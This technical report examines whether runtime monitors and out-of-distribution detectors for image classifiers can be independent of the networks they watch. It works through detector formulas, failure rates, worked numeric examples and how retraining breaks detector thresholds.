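# Whether runtime monitors for neural networks can be independent of the models they watch

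## Runtime monitors and four meanings of independence

A runtime monitor is a component that checks a neural network, called the monitored network, while it is in use and decides, for each prediction, whether the rest of the system may act on it. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) say its purpose is to find unsafe predictions and discard them before they lead to catastrophe in machines such as self-driving cars, surgical robots and drones that must land by themselves. In most of the research, the monitored network is a classifier, which assigns each input to one class from a fixed list.

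Safety engineers built monitors long before neural networks came into use. A mobile robot that must not hit anyone, for example, can compare its braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle its laser detects. Camera images don't allow such a rule. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) points out that raw pixel values give an emergency braking system nothing to check against a requirement to avoid collisions, so the monitor has to monitor the network that interprets the pixels. Many monitors do this using evidence from inside that network. Whether such a monitor can count as an independent check depends on how it and the network process an image, and on what "independent" means.

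### One image through a classifier

ResNet-50 is a widely used image classifier. The version described here is trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) resizes each test photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224. With three colour values per pixel, about 150,000 numbers enter the network. They pass through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from the output of earlier layers. A layer's activations together are its features. Features stay close to the raw image in early layers and carry more of its interpretation in later ones. The penultimate layer outputs 2,048 features, and the final layer turns those into 1,000 logits, one raw score per class.

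The last step, the softmax, converts logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. With three classes, cat, dog and horse, and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the prediction is "cat". Doubling the logits to 8, 4 and 2 leaves the prediction unchanged but raises its probability to about 0.98. Training affects the overall size of the logits, called the output scaling, so it can change the confidence a network reports without changing its answers.

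The probabilities also have to add up to one whatever the picture shows. Guérin and colleagues give the example of a frog shown to a classifier for cats and dogs. The network cannot answer correctly, and the softmax may well put most of the probability on either cat or dog.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input differs from the training data in kind, as the frog does, or in condition, as night images do for a network trained on daytime ones. When the difference is in condition, the boundary is hard to draw. Guérin and colleagues brightened images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of two, three and four. At factor two the images already look different, but the network still classifies four in five correctly, so it is unclear whether a monitor should reject them.

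The answer depends on whether the monitor is meant to detect unusual inputs or wrong predictions. These overlap only in part, since a network can succeed on an unusual image and fail on an ordinary one. A network's model scope is the set of inputs on which it is correct. Whether an input is unusual also depends on what it is compared with. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the car was designed for. A rare European sign is within those conditions but may still be out-of-distribution (OOD) for the network if too few training images contained it.

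### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

A typical monitor reduces each input to one number, the detector score, and compares it with a threshold. In this report, a high score means the input is unusual (Krumpl and colleagues use the opposite convention, which makes no substantive difference). The monitor accepts the prediction if the score is below the threshold and rejects it otherwise. When it rejects a prediction, the system needs a fallback, such as braking or handing control to a person.

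Suppose a monitor receives 1,000 images. Of these, 900 are in-distribution, meaning they resemble the training data, and 100 are out-of-distribution (OOD). An engineer has set the threshold so that the monitor rejects 5% of in-distribution images, which produces 45 false alarms. If the monitor also rejects 70 of the OOD images, it misses 30. A stricter threshold would reduce misses but increase false alarms.

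A 30% miss rate would be a good result on difficult data. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports a test of 21 post-hoc detectors, which are added to a trained network without retraining it, on OOD images from within ImageNet's own validation set. With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, the best pairing of network and detector still missed 64.4% of the OOD images. Miss rates are lower on easier data. For one large network, the best detectors missed 21.2% on average across other test sets and 65.0% on this one.

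An engineer can estimate the false alarm rate because in-distribution images are plentiful, but nobody has a representative sample of everything a system might meet outside its intended scope. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) therefore concludes that tests can rank advanced detectors on given datasets but cannot supply an absolute detection rate.

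Researchers often compare detectors without fixing a threshold, using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If higher scores mean more unusual inputs, the AUROC is the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. Suppose three in-distribution images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two OOD images score 0.5 and 0.9. The OOD image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Because the AUROC measures how well the scores rank inputs, an engineer who must choose one threshold still has to check the misses and false alarms at that threshold.

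All of these counts treat OOD inputs as what a monitor should catch, but for safety the relevant event is an error by the network. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021), rejecting a familiar image is a false alarm for an OOD detector, but a success for the system if the network misclassified that image. The paper tested three monitors on 79 datasets under a broad set of measures and found them no more accurate than a random monitor.

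### What a monitor reads

The same benchmark sorts monitors by where they get their data. Input monitors use only the network's input. One kind trains an autoencoder, a second network that compresses and reconstructs images, and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. Activation monitors use the network's internal values. A box monitor, for example, records the lowest and highest activations seen in training and raises an alarm when a new input produces activations outside that range. Output monitors use the logits or the softmax probabilities. The simplest reject predictions whose top probability is low. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar division in guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA, which identifies a model's input, its output and its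 internal representation of the situation as targets for runtime monitoring.

Post-hoc OOD detectors mostly work in the second and third ways. Of the 21 detectors in Krumpl and colleagues' study, seven mainly use the network's outputs, four the penultimate layer, and seven both. Two use layers from shallow to deep, and one uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the network's calculations are to small changes. None works from the image alone.

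Additional sensors complicate the division. A monitor can use lidar, which measures distances with laser light, to check whether a network has segmented a street scene plausibly. The network never processed the lidar data, but the monitor compares them with the network's prediction, so it still uses a value that the network computed.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) propose reserving the name "OOD monitor" for monitors that look only at input data. They argue that an abnormal activation could mean either that the image was unusual or that the network misread an ordinary one. They tested an input monitor and an activation monitor on a network that locates runways in landing images (an object detector, so not strictly a classifier). The input monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy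 and quantity of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. The activation monitor was a box monitor on the values of the network's last layer.

The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. As a share of all images, the input monitor caught errors on 4.1%, missed errors on 16.1% and raised false alarms on 15.0%. The box monitor caught errors on 4.0%, missed errors on 16.2% and raised false alarms on 6.6%, so it caught almost as many errors with less than half the false alarms. The input monitor did better at catching errors under heavy artificial noise, when the network failed on 81.6% of images. It rejected every image, while the box monitor caught errors on only 4.7%.

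### Four meanings of independence

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, uses "independence" in two senses. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* lists them as the absence of dependent failures that could violate a safety requirement, and organisational separation between parties. Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* defines dependent failures as those whose joint probability is not the product of their separate probabilities. They include cascading failures, where one element's failure causes another's, and common-cause failures, where a single event disables both. The related term "freedom from interference" is weaker because it excludes only cascading failures, as exida's *iso 26262 independence and related terms* explains.

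For monitors of neural networks, four meanings are worth keeping apart.

- *Separate inputs*: the monitor uses no value computed by the network.
- *Separate development*: different data, methods or people went into the monitor and the network. This comes in degrees, and one of the three can differ while the others stay the same.
- *Independent failure*: over a stated set of inputs, the monitor's misses are statistically unrelated to the network's errors.
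- *Separate assessment*: evidence about the monitor stays valid when the network changes.

Whether a monitor can be assessed separately from its network depends on the particular claim as much as on the components. If a monitor rejects every image below a certain brightness, it does so whichever network it is paired with. But a claim that it catches nine in ten of the network's errors depends on both, because retraining the network can change which inputs the network gets wrong.

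A monitor's assessments can depend on the network it watches even when its inputs don't. Roboticists have built monitors that can take in the same camera images as the network and learn from a record of past failures to predict the next one. Ferreira and colleagues call these introspection monitors in their survey. Such a monitor may need nothing from the network at runtime, but its training labels describe one version of the network and go out of date when an engineer installs another.

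A monitor can also be developed separately from a network without having separate inputs. A safety team that did not help build the network can design a box monitor for it afterwards, but the monitor will still run on the network's activations. Hodge and colleagues divide detectors into filters, which form part of the monitored model, and wrappers, which are separate algorithms around it. They say that wrappers make independent predictions but are often specific to one model.

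An autoencoder trained on the network's own training images has the opposite profile. It reads only the input, but neither component was trained on any rare condition missing from those images. The two may still fail on different inputs, because networks trained on the same data may learn different features.

Even together, separate inputs and separate development do not guarantee that a monitor and a network fail independently. Suppose one company builds a network and another builds an input monitor, using different datasets, but both systems share one camera. A dirty lens can hide a pedestrian from the network without triggering the monitor. Conversely, an activation monitor's misses might turn out to be unrelated to the network's errors on a given test set. Its failures would then be independent even though its inputs are not separate, but the finding would hold only for the version of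 the network tested.

A monitor can be assessed separately from the network when it has no bearing on most of the network's errors. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* gives the example of a hypothetical component intended for use in Germany. If half of all out-of-scope use happens abroad and a location check catches 99% of that half, the check catches 49.5% of all out-of-scope use. Retraining the network would not change that estimate, but the estimate does not cover misread images inside Germany.

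### Why engineers want independence

Target failure rates in aviation can be very low. Valentin and colleagues cite a limit for transport aircraft of one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for more than 100,000 years to log that many hours, so direct testing is impractical. An alternative is to combine two components and calculate their joint failure rate. If a network errs on one input in 1,000, a monitor fails on one in 1,000, and the two failures are independent, the monitor will miss a network error on one input in a million.

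Multiplying the two rates assumes that the monitor and the network fail independently, under conditions specified in probability models. Without that independence, the same two rates are compatible with a joint failure rate anywhere from zero to one in 1,000. The rate is one in 1,000 when the monitor misses exactly the inputs on which the network errs.

A monitor can do better than independence if it rejects images more often when the network is wrong. In Dario and colleagues' test on ordinary images, the network's error rate was 20.2% and the input monitor accepted 80.9% of all images. If the monitor's decisions were independent of the network's errors, 16.3% of images would have undetected errors. The measured figure was 16.1%, so the decisions were nearly unrelated to the errors, and the monitor did little better than random rejection at the same rate. The box monitor accepted 89.4% of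 images, which would give 18.1% undetected errors under independence, but the measured figure was 16.2%. It gained this advantage by reading the network's own values, which also ties it to that particular network.

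## How out-of-distribution detectors use the monitored network

Like the box monitor in the runway test, most post-hoc detectors use values the monitored network has already computed. Each uses a short formula to turn logits or features into a score. The detector depends on that network through the network's features and output scaling, any statistics the engineer fitted to its activations on training images, and the threshold.

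To compare the formulas, suppose a classifier with six classes receives two inputs. Input A produces a logit of 10 for its top class, 8 for a second class and −10 for each of the other four. Input B produces 9 for its top class and 6 for each of the other five. A's top logit is 2 above the next highest, and B's is 3 above all five others. A could be a clear photograph of one of two similar dog breeds, and B could be something that looks a little like every class.

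### Scores from the logits

The simplest detector scores an input as one minus the monitored network's largest softmax probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed this method as a starting point for others to improve on. Input A has a top probability of 0.881 and a score of 0.119. Input B has a top probability of 0.801 and a score of 0.199, so it counts as more unusual than A.

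In tests, the maximum softmax probability separated a CIFAR-10 classifier's own test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. Individual probabilities were still a poor guide. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average maximum probability of 91%, and the method worked only because real digits usually scored even higher. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) nevertheless described the maximum softmax probability as a general-purpose baseline that is not trivial to beat.

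The maximum softmax probability is also less reliable when a classifier has hundreds of classes. Many of the classes look alike, so the network may split its probability between several similar bird species even when the photograph is ordinary. The maximum is then low, and the detector treats a familiar picture as an unusual one. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) dropped the softmax and used the largest logit, with its sign reversed so that a high score means an unusual input. A scores −10 and B scores −9. The change raised the average AUROC from 0.852 to 0.872 with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and from 0.760 to 0.858 with one trained on Places365, a large set of scene photographs. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten fairly distinct classes, the two detectors performed almost equally well.

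Energy uses all the logits. For logits z₁ to z_K and a temperature T, usually 1, it is

E = −T · log(e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(z_K/T)).

When one logit is much larger than the rest, the energy is close to the negative of that logit, so it behaves like a smoothed maximum logit. The energy is −10.13 for A and −9.22 for B, so B is again the more unusual. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the advantage with a CIFAR-10 classifier that gave a top probability of 1.0 to one of its own test images and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number. The energies were much further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11. Across six OOD datasets, with thresholds set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, energy cut the average miss rate from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the six datasets.

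The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the energy plus the maximum logit. For A, that is −10.13 + 10 = −0.13, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. Adding the maximum logit removes the overall height of the logits, which the energy retains. Liu and colleagues argue that this height is useful because training pushes energy down on in-distribution images.

That argument has a gap that matters when someone retrains the network. The standard training loss for an image is its negative energy minus the logit of the correct class. If all six logits rise by 5, both terms rise by 5 and the loss doesn't change. The loss therefore constrains the differences between logits but not their common level, which depends on details such as the starting weights and the learning rate. Two networks can assign identical probabilities to every image and still have different energies and maximum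 logits.

A newer score does not depend on the logits' common level. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the average gap between the top logit and the others, because OOD images tend to have a lower top logit and higher values elsewhere. The average gap is 16.4 for A and 3 for B.

### ODIN

ODIN runs the network twice, altering the image between runs. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) designed it to improve on the maximum softmax probability.

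On the first pass, ODIN divides the logits by a temperature T, applies the softmax and finds the top probability, S. It then calculates the gradient of log S with respect to the image, which shows for each pixel value whether a small increase would raise or lower S. ODIN moves every pixel value by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that raises S:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x; T)).

The monitor runs the altered image x̃ through the network again and rejects the input if the new top probability is too low. The method works because the alteration tends to raise the top probability more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

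Both T and ε need tuning. Liang and colleagues tried ten temperatures between 1 and 1,000 and 21 values of ε between 0 and 0.004, and kept the pair that missed the fewest OOD images in a held-out sample. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, this gave T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0012. With 95% of in-distribution images accepted, the miss rate on one OOD dataset fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. For the same type of network trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the miss rate on a harder OOD dataset fell from 82.2% to 44.3%.

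At a temperature of 1,000, ODIN's class probabilities are nearly equal (with six classes, each is close to 1/6), but the small variation that remains is informative. At high temperatures, the top probability is approximately (1/K) · (1 + g/T), where K is the number of classes, T is the temperature, and g is the top logit minus the average logit. Without its pixel changes, ODIN at this temperature therefore ranks inputs almost exactly as the average-gap score of 2025 does.

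ODIN changes the pixels using a gradient with respect to the image. This gradient passes back through every layer, so ODIN depends directly on the early layers as well as on the logits.

### Statistics fitted to the features

Scores computed from logits need no record of the training data, except to set a threshold. Another group of detectors stores a description of the features the network computed from training images, and measures how poorly a new input's features fit it.

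An early monitor by Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka stored only which neurons were active. In many networks a neuron outputs either zero or a positive number, so a layer's activations can be recorded as a pattern of "off" and "on". The monitor raises an alarm when a new input's pattern is too far from every stored one. In *Outside the Box* (2019), Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling tried this method for comparison, and it ran out of memory on a layer of only 84 neurons.

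Their own box monitor keeps the actual activation values. To build it, an engineer runs the trained network on labelled training images, discards those it misclassifies and collects the activations of a chosen layer for each class. A clustering algorithm divides each class's activations into groups, and each group gets a box. In operation, the monitor looks up the boxes for the network's predicted class and accepts the prediction if the new activations lie inside one of them.

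The box monitor uses the network's prediction as well as its features. In the paper's two-neuron example, the box for one class runs from 0 to 0.04 on the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second. Activations of 0.02 and 0.30 fit that box, but the monitor accepts them only if the network also predicted that class.

Henzinger and colleagues prove that such a monitor never rejects an image used to build its boxes. This follows directly because each box contains the activations from which the engineer made it. The guarantee does not extend to a retrained network, in which the same images produce different activations that may fall outside the old boxes.

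A single odd training image can greatly enlarge a box. *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues) replaces the extremes with an interval for each neuron and class, centred on the mean and extending about two standard deviations either side. If a neuron's values follow a bell-shaped distribution, the interval covers about 95% of ordinary ones. With 80 independent neurons, only 0.95⁸⁰, or 1.7%, of ordinary images would pass if every neuron had to stay within its interval. The monitor therefore counts how many neurons are within their intervals and compares the count with a threshold.

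Detection depends heavily on which layer the detector uses. Hashemi and colleagues tested a network trained on some of the handwritten digits and detected 44.6% of the unfamiliar digits using the fifth of its eight layers, and 73.5% using the eighth.

Separate intervals ignore how neurons vary together. If two neurons are always high together or low together, an image that makes one high and the other low can pass both checks. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, deal with this by fitting intervals to each cluster of activations separately. Lee and colleagues had already used the Mahalanobis distance, which takes the correlations into account directly. For features h, a class mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary and how far they vary together, its square is

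M² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A shift of 0.5 from its mean in the first feature gives a distance of 0.5, while the same shift in the second gives a distance of 5, because the second normally varies much less. The detector calculates the distance to each class and scores the input by the smallest.

Nearest-neighbour detectors store the features of training images and score a new input by its distance to the *k*-th closest stored example. They make no assumption about the shape of the data. Krumpl and colleagues tried values of *k* from 50 to 1,000.

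### Clipping and rescaling the features

ReAct, ASH and SCALE change the features from the network's penultimate layer, and the final layer computes new logits from them. The detector usually takes the energy of those logits as its score. None of the three methods changes the network's stored weights.

ReAct clips large activations, on the idea that OOD images often produce a few abnormally high ones. It replaces each feature h with min(h, c), where c is a high percentile of the activations on in-distribution images. If c is 2 and the final layer multiplies a feature by 0.5, an activation of 12 adds 1 to the logit instead of 6. A class that scored highly because of one abnormally high activation loses most of its lead, and the energy rises.

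ASH removes the weaker activations and rescales the rest. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) note in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* that SCALE, a later method, gets its results from rescaling alone. The engineer must choose a percentile for each method. Krumpl and colleagues searched between the 65th and 95th percentiles for ASH and SCALE, and between the 70th and 99th for ReAct. They attribute the success of ReAct and SCALE on conventionally trained networks to a close fit with those networks' activation patterns, which newer training methods change.

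### Four points of coupling

A detector's most basic dependence on the monitored network is on its features, because even a detector that reads only logits depends on them indirectly. These features differ between architectures and between training runs. Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024) say in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that many existing detectors struggle to maintain their performance across architectures.

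Output scaling affects the maximum softmax probability, the maximum logit, energy and ODIN, along with ReAct, ASH and SCALE when they finish with an energy score. It does not affect detectors that read only the penultimate features. Engineers sometimes change the scaling after training to calibrate the network, which means making its confidence match its accuracy. They often do this by dividing all the logits by a temperature. This leaves the predictions unchanged, so the classifier team may have no reason to tell the monitor team about it.

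Fitted statistics include the stored patterns, boxes, intervals, means, covariances and neighbours, as well as ReAct's cap. Recalculating them can be quick. Henzinger and colleagues needed under three minutes on a laptop to cluster the activations from 60,000 training images of handwritten digits and build the boxes. But someone has to remember to recalculate them, and needs access to suitable training images.

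Every detector needs a threshold, even if it has nothing else to fit. Liu and colleagues set theirs by running in-distribution inputs through the network. In *Monitizer*, Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) present a tool with a library of 19 monitors, and they call each one a "monitor template" until it is configured for a particular network and dataset. The distinction is sensible because anyone can reuse the energy score's formula, but the component that rejects predictions in a vehicle consists of a formula, a network and a threshold.

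### What happens when the logits double

If an update to the six-class network doubles every logit, its predictions and accuracy stay the same, but the detector scores change.

| Quantity | A before | B before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.881 | 0.801 | 0.982 | 0.988 |
| Maximum logit | 10 | 9 | 20 | 18 |
| Energy, T = 1 | −10.13 | −9.22 | −20.02 | −18.01 |
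| Softmax at T = 1,000 (ODIN without pixel changes) | 0.1690 | 0.1671 | 0.1713 | 0.1675 |
| Average gap to the other logits | 16.4 | 3 | 32.8 | 6 |

The maximum softmax probability ranks B as the more unusual input before the update and A as the more unusual afterwards. A rival class whose logit is *d* below the top one adds e^(−d) to the softmax denominator, which lowers the top probability. A's single close rival adds e^(−2), or 0.135, while B's five rivals add 5e^(−3), or 0.249. After the logits double, these become e^(−4), or 0.018, and 5e^(−6), or 0.012. As the logits grow, the number of rivals matters less and the closeness of the nearest one matters more. The ranking switches when the logits have grown by a factor of log 5, about 1.61, where both inputs have a top probability of 0.962.

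Suppose the monitor rejects predictions with a top probability below 0.85, and B is an OOD image. Before the update, the monitor correctly accepts A and rejects B. Afterwards it accepts both. Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because any threshold low enough to accept A at 0.982 also accepts B at 0.988. The engineer would have to notice the change of scale and divide the logits by two before applying the softmax.

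The maximum logit holds up better because multiplying every logit by the same positive number cannot change which of two inputs has the larger maximum, so A still scores higher than B. However, the threshold has to be rescaled along with the logits. A monitor that rejected inputs with a maximum logit below 9.5 would have caught B before the update but would accept it afterwards, when its maximum logit is 18. Doubling the threshold to 19 restores the original decisions. If the update had halved the logits instead, the old threshold would have rejected both inputs, and the monitor would have raised false alarms.

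Doubling the logits can change how energy ranks two inputs, but it doesn't in the table because A's top logit is well above B's. If all of B's logits were 0.95 higher, B's energy would be −10.17, just below A's −10.13, and A would rank as more unusual. After doubling, B's energy would be −19.91 and A's −20.02, so B would rank as more unusual. Doubling the temperature along with the logits prevents this, because it exactly doubles the energy of every input.

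The stability of the maximum logit in this example is a best case, because a real update won't multiply every logit by the same number. If retraining raised B's logits by 20% and left A's unchanged, B's maximum would rise from 9 to 10.8 and overtake A's.

### Which changes break which detector

Doubling the logits is one of several changes that disturb a monitor without changing any prediction. Each change in the table below requires editing only the last stages of a network. The table assumes that the monitor keeps its old settings and that the pattern, box and interval monitors read the penultimate layer.

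| Change to the network | Detectors whose scores can change | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Double all logits | Maximum softmax, maximum logit, energy, ODIN, ReAct | Halve the logits before scoring |
| Add a constant to all of an image's logits, different for each image | Maximum logit, energy, ReAct | Use a score based on the gaps between logits |
| Reorder the features, and reorder the final layer's weights to match | On/off patterns, boxes, intervals, Mahalanobis, nearest neighbours | Refit the statistics |
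| Double the features and halve the final layer's weights | Boxes, intervals, Mahalanobis, nearest neighbours, ReAct | Refit the statistics and ReAct's cap |

The last three changes preserve the network's probabilities as well as its predictions, so no test of the classifier's outputs could reveal them. Reordering the features is the starkest case. The network computes exactly the same function as before, and its box monitor compares each neuron's activation with limits recorded for a different neuron. (Nearest-neighbour detectors escape the doubling of features if they first scale each feature vector to length one. On/off patterns escape it too, since twice zero is still zero.)

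Ordinary retraining mixes these effects. If an engineer retrains a network from new random weights, there is no reason to expect its hundredth feature to correspond to the old network's hundredth feature, so the old statistics are useless. Fine-tuning, which continues from the existing weights, may move the features only slightly. The old boxes will then seem to work, which could be more dangerous than an obvious failure if nobody checks how many misses and false alarms the fine-tuning has added.

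Training methods also affect the output scaling predictably. When the target probability for the correct class is 1, as in ordinary training, widening the gap between the correct logit and the others always reduces the loss, so the gap tends to keep growing during training. Label smoothing sets a softer target. If the target is 0.9 for the correct class and 0.02 for each of the other five, the loss is lowest when the correct logit is log(0.9/0.02), or about 3.8, above the others, and a wider gap increases the loss. Switching to label smoothing can therefore shrink a network's logits even if its accuracy barely changes or improves.

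Other methods for improving accuracy also change the features. MixUp trains a network on blends of two images, and CutMix on images with a patch from another pasted in. Krumpl and colleagues report that aggressive regularisation of this kind compresses the features and narrows the spread of maximum logits, so that in-distribution and OOD images overlap more. In their experiments on retrained networks, how much this harms detection varies by detector. Refitting a detector's statistics can correct for features that have been reordered or rescaled, but it cannot separate two images that the new features no longer distinguish.

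None of this requires a shared software fault. B would still get through if the network and the monitor ran on separate computers, separate teams had written their code, and neither program had a bug. The monitor would apply the correct formula to the logits it received from the network and compare the result with the threshold in its specification. Tests of the monitor's code on stored logits would give the same results before and after the update, because the code has not changed. A search for cascading failures might also miss the problem, because it starts from a component that has failed, and here the network classifies every image as it did before.

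## What the definitions imply about dependence

A better formula can avoid some of these problems, but no formula can remove the part of a monitor's dependence on the network that comes from what the monitor is supposed to detect. Guérin and colleagues distinguish two detection targets that researchers often treat as one, and only one of them is defined in terms of the monitored network.

### Two ideal monitors

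Write f for the network, x for an input and Ω(x) for the correct answer. In symbols, the network's model scope is

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

The ideal error detector accepts all and only the inputs in D_f. The ideal OOD detector accepts all and only the inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Only the error detector's definition involves the network f.

Two networks with equal accuracy share an ideal error detector only if they fail on exactly the same inputs, although their wrong answers may differ. Suppose two networks each classify 95 of the same 100 test images correctly, but one fails on images 1 to 5 and the other on images 6 to 10. The ideal error detector for the first network, if used on the second, would miss all five errors and raise five false alarms.

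Two networks trained on the same data have the same ideal OOD detector. But engineers often retrain a network to add data, which can change the ideal detector. For example, once the training set includes night images, the ideal detector no longer rejects them.

Both definitions are standards for grading a monitor, and an engineer can grade the same energy score or box monitor against either. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) also proposes detecting any input the deployed model cannot predict correctly, whether because of a new class or changed conditions. Dario and colleagues describe model scope as the inputs on which a network is acceptably accurate, a description that suits networks that output a measurement, such as a runway's position.

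Valentin and colleagues define "out-of-model-scope" differently. They call an input out of scope if it fails to activate the internal features that the network's final stage relies on. The network could therefore make a correct prediction by luck on an out-of-scope input. Under this definition, both what the monitor tries to detect and the evidence it uses are inside the same network.

### How many errors a perfect OOD detector misses

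A perfect OOD detector would still make mistakes as an error detector. It would reject unusual inputs that the network classifies correctly, which makes the system less available, and accept ordinary inputs that the network gets wrong, which makes the system less safe. If every OOD input belongs to a new class, as the frog did, the network gets all of them wrong, so the detector is right to reject them and its only mistakes are on ordinary inputs.

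Guérin and colleagues measured both effects using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They paired each dataset with nine OOD sets: three with new classes, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated test images, and three with adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to make a network fail. They tested each pairing on two network architectures, ResNet and DenseNet, for a total of 54 combinations.

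The researchers knew where each image came from, so they simulated a perfect OOD detector by rejecting every image in the OOD set and accepting every image in the ordinary test set. They calculated its recall, the share of the network's errors that it rejected, and its precision, the share of its rejections that were errors. For new classes, precision was 1 by definition, but the median recall over 18 combinations was below 0.93, so in at least half of them the perfect detector accepted more than 7% of the network's errors. For altered conditions and adversarial images, it missed a larger share of the errors, and its precision was also lower.

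Recall also depends on how common OOD images are in the test. Suppose a network misclassifies 5% of 10,000 ordinary images, which makes 500 errors, and the test adds 10,000 images of new classes. A perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of 10,500 errors, or 95%. If the test adds only 100 such images, which may be closer to normal operation, the detector catches 100 of 600 errors, or 17%. If retraining then halves the network's errors on ordinary images, the share rises to 100 of 350, or 29%, even though the detector makes the same decision on every image as before.

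Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors: the Mahalanobis distance, the box monitor, the maximum softmax probability, energy, and ReAct combined with each of the last two. For monitors that need a threshold, they chose the one that best balanced recall and precision. The box monitor clearly had the highest recall for errors, but it had no clear lead for OOD inputs. An engineer who chose a monitor based on OOD results could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

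The difference also affects how an engineer should fit a monitor. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that a network usually misclassifies some of its training images, although all of them are in-distribution. Guérin and colleagues' ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Leaving such images out when fitting a simple box monitor raised its average recall for errors from 0.75 to 0.77, while its precision stayed at about 0.68. The gain is small, but the list of images to leave out is specific to one network, so an engineer who retrains the network needs a new list.

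### What identical features rule out

A monitor that reads a network's features depends on the network for what it can detect, as well as for its target. It computes its score as s(x) = g(h(x)), where h(x) is the features and g is the formula the engineer chose. If two inputs have identical features, so that h(x) = h(x′), then s(x) = s(x′) for every possible g, and the monitor cannot distinguish them.

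Suppose a classifier sorts metal parts into short and long. Each input has two coordinates, a length of 1 or 2 and a colour value of 0 for grey or 3 for red. All the training parts are grey. Colour doesn't help separate short parts from long ones, so the network's only feature is length. The OOD parts are red. Half the parts of each colour are short.

A detector that reads only this feature gives every short part some score *a* and every long part some score *b*. Its AUROC is the probability that a random red part scores higher than a random grey one, counting ties as half. The four combinations of short and long are equally likely, and the two in which both parts have the same length are ties. If *a* and *b* differ, the red part scores higher in one of the two mixed pairs and lower in the other, so the AUROC is (½ + ½ + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5. If *a* equals *b*, all four pairs are ties and the AUROC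 is again 0.5. A monitor that uses the colour value from the input as its score ranks the red part higher in all four pairs, so its AUROC is 1.

Whether that monitor is useful for safety depends on what the red parts are. If they are ordinary parts that someone has painted, the network still labels them correctly, and every rejection is a false alarm. If they are a different product that belongs in neither class, every prediction about them is wrong, and the monitor catches every error.

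In practice, the features of OOD and ordinary inputs usually overlap only partially. If 60% of OOD inputs have features distributed exactly like those of ordinary inputs and the other 40% can always be told apart, the highest AUROC a monitor can achieve from the features is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. A monitor that sees only the logits can have a lower limit, because the final layer computes them from the features and may discard information but cannot restore any.

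The same reasoning applies to errors. Two inputs with identical features get the same prediction. If their correct answers differ, the network is wrong on at least one, and no monitor that reads only those features can accept the right prediction and reject the wrong one. Such a monitor may still catch errors that arise because the final layer uses the features poorly, but it cannot single out errors that arise because the network discarded the information needed to avoid them.

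The limit is weaker for a monitor that reads several layers, because two inputs are then indistinguishable only if their activations are identical in all of those layers. If the parts classifier has an early layer that still encodes colour, a monitor on that layer can reach an AUROC of 1. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports better OOD detection from Mahalanobis distances on features at several scales, and worse detection when training forced each class's features into a compact cluster.

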